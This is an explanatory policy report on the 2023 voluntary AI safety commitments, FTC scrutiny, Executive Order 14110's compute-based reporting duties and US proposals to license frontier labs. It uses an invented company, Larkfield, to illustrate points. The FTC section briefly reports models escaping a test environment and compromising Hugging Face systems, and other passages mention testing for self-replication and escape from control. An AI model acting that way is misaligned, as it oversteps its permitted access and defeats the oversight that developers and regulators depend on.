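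Transformer also cited a problem that a review of published documents would probably miss. An OpenAI employee had told the Washington Post that the company squeezed testing of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had red-teamed the model. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained more generally that outsiders did not know exactly what the companies' red teams tested for or what they found.

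Several companies have published accounts of their own compliance, which need to be read with some caution. Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing, although the study gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a bug bounty program without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic maintains a page that lists the actions it has taken on each commitment. Wang and colleagues praised the page as a model for others but noted that it doesn't prove compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines the 2023 pledges together with later company policies, criticizes the whole arrangement because the labs define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and interpret the results.

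Newer assessments cover a wider set of promises, so they are only indirect evidence about the 2023 pledges. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade the largest developers in its AI Safety Index. For the winter 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies using public material and survey answers from five of them, and few grades were above a C (Fortune, 2025). The summer 2026 edition graded nine companies in six categories, two of which, risk assessment and information sharing, overlap with the pledges. On a scale where a C is about 2, Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

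The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its top four places to the four companies it graded that had signed the 2023 pledges, with Meta fourth. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, had never signed. This is weak evidence that the pledges helped, because careful companies may have been more willing to sign. One encouraging sign for the red-teaming promise is that OpenAI led the risk assessment category, thanks to a broader set of evaluations and its work with a range of external testers.

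Reviewers for the same edition also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier safety commitments, including commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those changes did not breach the 2023 text, which contains no promise to pause, but they show how easily a company can revise a commitment it wrote for itself.

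The companies' later promises, like the White House text, were often too vague for outsiders to determine whether they had been kept. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared these with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%.

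### Whether a broken promise has legal consequences

The 2023 commitments are not legally binding, but the FTC can act if a broken promise deceived consumers, and it has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, it has to show three things:

- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
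- It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The claim or omission was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose Larkfield tells hospitals on its sales page that outside experts test every major model before release, but it released Heron with no outside testing. The FTC would have a fairly strong case because the claim is specific, is false when a customer reads it, and concerns safety, which the agency presumes matters to buyers.

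The case would be much weaker if Larkfield had only signed the White House text in 2023 and stopped outside testing three years later. The FTC would have to argue that a document negotiated with the government was also a claim to consumers, that consumers could still rely on it, and that it covered Heron. Larkfield would reply that it meant the promise when it made it and changed its practice later. Many of the eight commitments are also too vague to be clearly false. Firm promises, such as outside testing and limits on access to model weights, are the best candidates for a deception case, especially where a company has repeated them in its own marketing.

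Even a successful case may not cost the company much at first. The FTC usually begins by ordering the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. Google, for example, paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, in violation of an earlier privacy settlement.

Unlike academic researchers, the FTC can demand internal documents. It had been examining since 2023 whether OpenAI's ChatGPT violated consumer protection law (Claims Journal, 2025), and it opened a broader investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. An agency spokesperson confirmed the new inquiry on September 30. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at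 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

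The FTC has confirmed only that it is looking into possible consumer protection violations, and neither Curi nor Walker mentions the 2023 pledges, so the subpoenas should not be read as enforcement of those pledges. The request for marketing materials would fit a deception case, since the agency would need to know what the companies told their customers. But the FTC can also pursue a practice as unfair, which requires no broken promise. It would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. That theory might better fit a model that breaks into another company's systems during testing.

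Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has argued that AI should not be sold unless it is safe, but he also distrusts the companies' calls for regulation. Walker reported that Ferguson thinks the leading firms are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. By early December 2026 the FTC had announced no charges against either company, but a group of state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the subpoenas went out, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

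## The duty to report large training runs, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government some of what they had previously only promised to publish or share. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports on the largest training runs, the security of model weights and the results of red-teaming. Commerce sent companies one mandatory survey and proposed a rule to make quarterly reports a permanent requirement, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

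### Which models and computers the order covered

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that:

- learns from broad data
- generally uses self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data without people labeling each example
- has at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights)
- works across a wide range of contexts
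- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically against many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to block these uses.

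Nobody can check the last part of this definition before a model exists. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied its own until Commerce did so:

- **General models:** more than 10^26 operations of training compute.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins:** more than 10^23 operations.
- **Computing clusters:** machines in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

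The reporting duty covers "any model" above these thresholds, even one that turns out to be harmless, but not a dangerous model below them that fits every part of the definition.

### What companies had to report

The duty covered companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. They had to report on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
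- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Any company, other organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cloud provider could therefore have to report even if it trained no models of its own.

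The order told NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They did not have to run these tests, so if Larkfield had never checked whether Heron could copy itself, it would have had nothing to report. The 2023 pledges partly filled this gap, since the companies had promised to test for much the same dangers.

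### The arithmetic of the thresholds

In the rule of thumb for training compute, the six comes from two operations per weight when the model processes a piece of text (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works backward to adjust the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion pieces of text:

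6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is well below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach it, Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens.

The counting method can decide whether a company has to report. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and a company that counted that step as one operation would halve its total. Heron, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would appear to have used 6 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later addressed this in its proposed rule, which counts the combined step as two operations.

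The cluster threshold corresponds to about a month of training. At its theoretical peak, a cluster of 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 in a million seconds:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs use only part of a cluster's peak speed because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, the same run takes about 29 days. At that rate, a biological model could reach its own threshold of 10^23 operations on this cluster in about 42 minutes. A company whose cluster is a tenth as fast could also pass 10^26 operations, but it would need about 290 days at the same utilization.

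Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2024, can perform at most roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to meet the threshold. The chip is twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify which kind of number to use.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer could train a model on rented American computers without owning a cluster. Section 4.2 therefore directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The companies would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until Commerce chose other criteria, the requirement would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster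 that met the order's cluster threshold.

The order extended the checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services, since customers could otherwise avoid the checks by buying through a reseller. US providers would have to bar resellers that did not report such training runs. They would also have to ensure that resellers verified the identity of foreign account holders and kept records of their names, addresses, payment details, contact information and IP addresses.

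These checks had a separate legal basis. In a message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*), Biden tied them to an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which the order traces to 2015. That emergency let him use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad control over foreign transactions. Arguments about the Defense Production Act therefore did not affect the cloud provisions. Commerce had proposed a rule by January 29, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). It had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

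### One survey and an unfinished rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty on developers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to do so, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the duty.

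Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (quoted in Mintz, *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones*, 2024). The survey could inform officials about safety but gave them no power to delay a release. The public cannot judge how useful the answers were, because the Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential.

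The Bureau of Industry and Security later described this as a pilot survey in its announcement of the permanent system, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, and comments were due by October 11.

The proposal would have required companies to report plans up to six months ahead. If the rule had taken effect and Larkfield had planned to start training Heron in August 2025, it would have had to email BIS by April 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and Larkfield would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to any clarifying questions. It would have had to report again every quarter while it had activities above the thresholds, then confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

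BIS had to ask about the order's three topics but could also ask about anything else related to the models' safety and reliability or to national security risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought this open-ended power was important. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) contrasted it with the voluntary commitments, under which companies could share whatever they wanted whenever they wanted.

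The proposal kept 10^26 for general models and moved biological models to a separate survey. It made larger changes to the cluster threshold:

- The minimum connection speed rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.
- The machines no longer had to be in a single data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between connected buildings.
- Companies had to leave out "sparsity", a technique that lets some chips skip zeros in a calculation and that can double their advertised speed.

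The proposal also defined training to include later stages, such as learning from human feedback. But it counted the operations in a "training run" and did not make clear whether a company had to add the stages together. If Larkfield used 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 5 × 10^25 for later stages, the total would pass the threshold, although neither amount would alone.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that they would spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on the survey. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

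### What companies and advocates told BIS

Most of the companies' requests concerned the details of the proposal. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. None of the leading labs that commented objected to mandatory reporting itself.

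The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the order's aims but warned that quarterly reports would significantly burden developers (SIIA, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company had to keep reporting the same cluster every quarter, and wanted the reports exempt from public records requests.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors light regulation, urged BIS to assess what models could do instead of relying on compute alone in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024). ITIF also wanted requirements suited to both open and closed models. It pointed to the questions about who possesses the weights, which a company that publishes its weights cannot fully answer because it cannot list everyone who has downloaded them.

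Supporters wanted to keep or extend the system. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* called the reporting process well designed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outsiders could also report. This would have addressed a weakness in the proposal, which otherwise relied on companies to describe their own models accurately.

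The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It objected that the reporting would continue indefinitely and put trade secrets at risk, and that the rule misused emergency powers.

Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version unless the next administration changed course. The rule was still unfinished in mid-November 2024 (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). BIS never finalized it, so no company had to file a quarterly report.

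### Which models crossed the line

No general-purpose model on the market was publicly known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training while the order was in force. In September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train major models. At least one model exceeded the lower threshold for biological models. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024, used about 10^24 operations, ten times the limit.

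xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, was the first general-purpose model widely believed to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. xAI did not publish a total, but Epoch AI estimated several times 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released later that month, probably passed the threshold too, as did xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. A complete list is impossible because the leading labs rarely disclose their training compute.

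The duty applied to ongoing and planned training, and Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were almost certainly in training before the revocation. Officials could therefore have learned about both models months before the public did. Whether they did is unknown because the survey answers are confidential.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports and inspect records "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. The power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Act defines national defense broadly, to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

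Republican officials attacked the use of this power almost immediately. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said "There's not a national emergency" on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). At a March 2024 hearing, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the hearing that the letter described the order as "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Mace also worried that the reports would give foreign hackers a list of targets.

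In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), an administration official responded that the reporting requirement was not an approval process and called it "really just an information gathering exercise". This rebuts the charge that the order created a license, since companies could train and release models without waiting for a reply, but it does not show that Congress had authorized the government to collect the information.

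The objection that there was no emergency is weak, because the Act's text did not limit section 705 to emergencies. Even Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student who wrote the most detailed case against the order, quotes the Act's reference to defense needs during "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Past practice gives the objection some support. Bullock notes that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush, commenting on a bill he had just signed, said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on American industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business.

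A better objection is that the government wanted the information for something other than defense production. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that section 705 of the Defense Production Act only supports the Act's other work, which has historically dealt with shortages of goods such as steel, minerals and medical supplies. AI was not in short supply. She thinks the reports would mainly have helped officials design future regulation, and that courts would require a clear connection between the reports and the Act's purposes. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision about a different statute.

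BIS tried to show such a connection for each kind of information. It argued that the military would need AI in aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software, and that officials therefore had to know how many companies were building advanced models so they could decide whether to encourage more. It said officials needed safety test results because an unreliable model could cause deadly accidents in military equipment, and security details because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model. They also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defense industry could prepare for enemies who used them.

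This justification is more specific than Mehra allows. Some of the purposes she criticizes, such as labeling AI-generated content, come from the order's general statements of policy, whereas section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure. But her suspicion about future regulation is reasonable, since even Bullock, who thought the rule was lawful, welcomed it as "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models". A court would have had to decide whether the defense purpose was enough if officials also hoped to use the information to regulate.

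**Duration.** The proposed rule required quarterly reports with no end date, which was new. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time studies of particular industries, including one of AI in 1994. Bullock points out that the Act doesn't require surveys to end, and that presidents of both parties have used it well beyond weapons production, such as to supply natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. The January 2024 survey was much closer to past practice than the proposed rule, so a court could have upheld the survey and rejected the quarterly reports.

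Mehra also suggests that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. That argument seems weak for a reporting duty. BIS estimated that compliance would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which comes to $1.5 million even at an assumed $300 an hour. Mehra says compliance could also delay products, which would cost more, but the proposed rule did not require a company to wait for BIS before a release.

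On balance, Bullock's reading of the text is better, though the permanent duty was less secure than he suggests. Even Mehra thinks a president could lawfully use the Act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the order focused on specific foreign threats. No court settled the question. Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the duty could have sued, and none of the leading labs seemed inclined to.

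The dispute returned in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts. Biden had used only the Title VII power to gather information. Rozenshtein calls the difference "an enormous escalation" and notes that Republicans had described even Biden's milder use as overreach. Biden's order also made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI.

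The Act needs regular renewal. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, so Biden's reporting duty would probably have lost its legal basis for several weeks even if Trump had kept the order. As of August 2026, those powers were due to expire again on September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them to 2031. The bill would let the government put its own orders first only in declared emergencies and disasters, but would leave its power to obtain information mostly intact. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

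### Whether compute is a good proxy for danger

A threshold of 10^26 operations is useful only if models above it are more likely to be dangerous than models below it. This was a reasonable assumption in 2023, because the most capable models were generally those trained with the most compute. It has since become less reliable.

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, although with wide uncertainty. If that pace continued, a capability that required 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have required only about 4 × 10^24 three years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in December 2024 how far efficiency could go. Its V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for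 each piece of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion pieces:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a tenth of the compute behind Llama 3.1's largest version, yet DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most of its tests. (The reporting duty would not have applied to DeepSeek in any case, because it covered US companies and people in the United States.)

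Another gap in BIS's proposal was the compute a model uses while answering. The day after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register, OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through long chains of reasoning before it replies. The proposal would have counted the extra training that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute used for the reasoning itself. The cluster reports would have helped a little by telling officials who had the hardware to run powerful models at scale.

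Small specialized models can also be dangerous. The order accounted for this in biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, but had no equivalent for small models built for hacking or chemistry. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, giving it some of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The compute used to train the small model would then be a poor indicator of its abilities.

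The main argument for a compute threshold is still that a company can apply it before training. ITIF preferred the capability-based approach to assessing risk in AISI's July 2024 draft guidelines, but acknowledged that it can be unclear how a model's capabilities relate to its potential for harm. With only a capability test, BIS would also not have learned of Heron until Larkfield had trained it, too late to ask how the company was protecting the training run from spies.

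The two approaches can also work together, as they did in the BIS proposal. Compute determined who had to answer questions, several of which were about capabilities and red-team results. A mistake in this first step would have had fairly minor consequences. If Heron turned out to be harmless, Larkfield would have wasted some staff time on the reports. The same threshold would be much harder to defend as a trigger for banning a model or delaying its release.

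Commerce could update the threshold, but it was not obvious whether to raise or lower it. As algorithms improved, Commerce would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same dangerous abilities, which would bring in more and smaller developers. It would have to raise the threshold as companies built larger clusters if it wanted to cover only the few at the frontier. BIS said its updates might limit the number of companies covered, which suggests it was leaning toward raising the threshold.

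Lawmakers and officials had not settled on one method by 2026. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, uses 10^26 but counts later training toward the total, a question BIS had left open. Trump's June 2026 order instead relies on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those tests could catch a small model unusually good at hacking. But a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will qualify, and a model that could help make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

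## What licensing a frontier lab means, and who proposed it

The reporting duty let officials learn about a powerful model but, unlike a licensing requirement, gave them no way to stop it. Between May 2023 and December 2024, company executives, researchers and senators of both parties proposed requiring frontier labs to get the government's permission to train or release their most capable models. The proposals differed a good deal in what would require permission, and Congress never voted on any of them.

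### What makes a rule a license

A license is government permission that a company must get before it does something, and that the government can refuse or later withdraw. A reporting rule or a duty of care does not make Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, wait for permission.

Registration, certification and audits can also look like licenses. Under a registration rule, Larkfield files its name and some facts about its model, and can go ahead once the form is complete. Under certification, an outside body confirms that a model meets a standard. Larkfield can advertise the certificate, but if the scheme is voluntary, it can sell the model without one. In an audit, inspectors check and record whether Larkfield follows the rules, and somebody else decides what to do about their findings.

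A rule can work as a license without being called one. A federal program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to "register", but they must also carry out security risk assessments and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues therefore count it as a case where the government must approve research before it begins. In its *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap*, the Future of Life Institute wanted independent auditors to have the authority to prohibit the release of an advanced system that posed a significant unresolved risk, which would in effect make the audit a license.

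### The company, the training run, the release or the data center

A licensing law also has to specify what the license is for, and there are four main candidates.

Banks need a license to operate, and the government could treat frontier labs the same way. Larkfield would prove once that it had competent staff, good security and a sound testing program, and could then build models without seeking approval for each one. The regulator could threaten to revoke the license, which would stop the whole business, but it might know little about any particular model.

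A license for the training run would come before any other check on a model. It could protect against theft from the lab, and it would cover a model that Larkfield meant to use only internally. But nobody would know yet what the model could do, so officials could judge only the company's plans and precautions.

A license for the release resembles the approval of a new drug, in that the regulator sees test results for the finished model before the public gets it. That review comes too late if spies have already copied the weights. The law would also have to define "release", so that Larkfield would know whether it needed a new license if it first gave the model to ten thousand trial customers, or retrained it slightly every month.

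The fourth option is to license the data center. If operators may run only licensed models, a lab without a license has nowhere to train. The regulator also gets a second source of information, because the operator can see a very large training run even if the lab doesn't report it.

### The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

Licensing became a serious topic in Congress at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

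Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman gave three:

1. **An agency.** It would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the license away.
2. **Safety standards.** A model would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
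3. **Independent audits.** Outside experts, and not only the company or the agency, would check whether the model met the standards.

He was less definite about which activity would need the license. His opening statement covered both development and release, and he told Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri that a model should have to pass safety standards even before training.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman to define which models the law would cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He also wanted to leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects working with less capable models. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone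 could design a license for such a vast technology, Altman replied that he meant it for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not the models of 2023.

Marcus also wanted approval before release, but tied it to the number of users. He proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company released a system to, for example, 100 million people. The developer would have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. He wanted an agency that could recall products, and thought AI probably needed a Cabinet-level organization.

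Montgomery disagreed with both of them about where regulation should start. IBM favored what it called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI and the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Under this approach, a bank that uses a model to decide on loans would have to meet strict requirements, but the model itself would need no approval. When Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina pressed her on whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." But IBM's opposition was softer than people sometimes remember. Asked about a license for the tools themselves, Montgomery answered "some of them, potentially, yes", and she later told Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for a specialized monitoring agency.

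The senators were unusually receptive. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the chair of the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Graham compared AI to nuclear power and wanted "an agency that issues them a license and can take it away". Peter Welch of Vermont had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and needed an agency. The law firm Pillsbury's *Congress Federal AI Regulatory Agency* lists Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of such an agency.

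Others had doubts that later mattered. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, warned that a new agency would need money and scientific expertise, or "you guys will run circles around them". Kennedy called Marcus's drug-style review a good answer but was not sure he agreed.

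### From Altman's suggestion to draft legislation

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed Altman's call nine days later. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed licenses for developing and deploying "highly capable" models, and for operating the data centers that run them. A data center operator would have to prove that its cybersecurity and physical security were adequate, and might have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, which would help the regulator catch a lab training without permission. Microsoft would need these licenses itself, because it ran such data centers, including one in Iowa that it had built for OpenAI's exclusive use. The company suggested starting with a compute threshold, which it considered imperfect, and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities.

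In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out the options more cautiously, treating licensing as one of three ways to enforce safety standards, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that could fine companies for violations. They thought a license was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate, and warned that requiring one for the models of that time could be excessive. They also wanted the government to invest first in safety standards, reliable tests and expert staff. This order is sensible because a regulator without good tests would have little basis for granting or refusing a license.

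The paper describes a license to release a model as the more familiar kind, but says it would probably not be enough, because labs use their models internally and thieves can steal them before release. A license to develop a model might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. There are precedents for regulating research this early. For example, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even to test it. The paper also quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, who also called for a licensing regime and wanted to stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models.

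Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing in September 2023. Their one-page outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would license developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk situations like facial recognition. It therefore covers more than frontier models, since a facial recognition system can be quite small. It also includes Hawley's preferred remedy, a right for people harmed by AI to sue.

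The outline is vague about the license. Its heading calls for a licensing regime, but the sentence below it only requires companies to "register" with an independent oversight body. The body could presumably refuse a company that lacked a testing program, because the license depends on having one. But the outline does not specify whether a company would need permission for each model, or whether the body could block a model that did badly in its tests.

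The most restrictive plan was *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), from Gladstone AI, a small company that the State Department had commissioned to study the risks. The company began work in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and spoke with more than 200 people, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. News reports often called the plan government-commissioned, which is accurate, but its cover page states that the views are not those of the State Department or the government.

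Gladstone proposed temporary safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain, then a new regulatory agency, and finally international rules (Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report*, 2024). Companies would need permission to train and deploy models above one level of compute, and training above a higher level would be illegal. Gladstone also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. The plan's compute figures drew a lot of criticism. In a reply to *On the Gladstone Report*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Gladstone said that all the figures were only examples of how an agency could calculate its thresholds, and that the agency would need freedom to set its own because the field was changing so quickly.

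The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a law with similar ideas. The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) corresponds to the domestic legislation part of Gladstone's plan. *Model Legislation* (2024), the group's page for the April version, lists permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The emergency powers drew objections, and in a *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, answered a critic who had said they could last six months. He wrote that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

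Also in April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent, published a narrower framework. It covered only extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those fields. Developers would notify the government before training a model and would need a license before releasing it. Licenses would be tiered, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release and a riskier one only for release to vetted customers. The senators left open which agency would be in charge, with options including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new body.

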